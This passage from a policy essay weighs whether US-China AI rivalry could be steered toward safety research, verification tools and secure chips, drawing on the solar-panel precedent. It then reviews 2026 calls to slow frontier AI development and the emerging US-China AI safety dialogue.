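If rivalry mostly rewards building, governments could try to direct it towards things that lower the risk, such as safety research, tools for verifying what another country's data centres are doing, and chips that are harder to steal from or misuse.

Abiri offers an encouraging precedent, writing that environmental standards did not kill the car industry but "created Tesla and BYD". That overstates their role, since BYD also had subsidies and a protected home market for batteries. But China's electric-vehicle quotas for carmakers did create demand for cleaner cars before most drivers wanted them.

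Cheap solar panels lowered a shared risk because people bought them, their cost fell as production grew, and they worked just as well in a rival country. Manufacturers also kept the money from each sale, so they had a reason to compete even though everyone shared the climate benefit. The table applies the same conditions to AI.

| Product | Who would buy it | Would its cost fall? | Would rivals benefit? |
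|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Households and power companies | Yes, about 20% per doubling of production | Yes, unless tariffs keep the panels out |
| AI safety research | Few customers, unless it makes a product better | Unknown | Yes, if researchers publish it |
| Verification tools | Governments with an agreement to verify | Probably, for standard equipment | Yes, both sides would need them |
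| Secure chips | AI companies and armed forces | Probably, with mass production | Only if they can buy and trust the chips |

Safety research spreads easily, but it lacks a buyer. The leaks that Arbel and Tokson describe are bad for a country trying to protect its lead, but they would help a good safety technique reach China. Suppose a safety test costs $20 million and delays a model by a month, during which the company loses $100 million of profit to a competitor. To break even, the company needs $120 million in extra profit from customers who prefer a tested model. Halving the price of the test saves $10 million, while halving the delay saves $50 million. A race to speed up testing would therefore do more to make it affordable than a race to lower its price.

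Governments could create some of the demand for safer AI, as Germany did for solar power when it paid above-market prices. They could buy only AI that has passed certain tests, or require the tests by law, which would remove the advantage of skipping them. Customers already pay for AI that makes fewer mistakes in ordinary work, but those mistakes are only part of the danger. A model can be excellent at accounting and still help someone make a biological weapon. More reliable AI may also sell faster, which would speed up the race that safety research was meant to make less dangerous.

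Verification tools would have a market only after governments agreed on something to verify. But governments are more likely to sign a treaty if they know they can check compliance, so waiting for one before developing the tools may be a mistake. Governments could pay for prototypes first. The main joint clean-energy research programmes of the Obama years had no targets and apparently produced no major breakthroughs. A prize for a device that passes a specific test would give developers a clear target.

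Secure chips have the most obvious buyers but offer rivals the least protection. Washington will not sell its best AI chips to China, so China would not get any protection built into them. Beijing would also distrust an American chip that could report its location. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market.

Of the three, safety research with a guaranteed government buyer is the most like the solar panel, but even it is not a close equivalent. China installed more solar power than any other country and kept opening coal plants, because new clean power did not force anyone to close old power stations. Similarly, better safety techniques would not by themselves stop a company from training a dangerous model, so some limit on what companies may build would still be necessary.

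### The calls to slow down in 2026

Two appeals in 2026 concerned the pace of AI development itself: a July letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

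The theory of free riding predicts the difference between what Anthropic promised and what Amodei proposed. A company can admit evaluators without giving up much, whatever its competitors do, but if it slows down alone, it may lose customers without making the world much safer. Amodei had also spent years warning about China, so his essay shows that someone can fear losing to China and still want a slower race.

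After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said America opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

The US government is nevertheless talking to Beijing. At the September meeting, the two presidents agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release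 and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Bessent said the presidents had also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency reported more vaguely that Xi told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but that phrase will mean little until the governments explain what it covers.

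The climate talks suggest what a US-China dialogue on AI could achieve. The 2014 joint announcement mattered less for its targets than for weakening the American objection that China was doing nothing. Opponents of AI regulation make the same objection today. A principle about weapons does not answer it, because companies could still train and release whatever they like. A joint promise to hold back models that fail a particular safety test would be a much better answer. China already tests models for political content, so it has officials who could add such a test.

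The climate record also suggests that an unrelated dispute could shut down the new alert channel. In August 2022 Beijing suspended climate talks because of a visit to Taiwan. The channel would be most useful during a crisis, when one government might mistake an AI accident for an attack, but that is also when Beijing has been most likely to stop talking. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could agree to keep the channel open even if all other cooperation stops.
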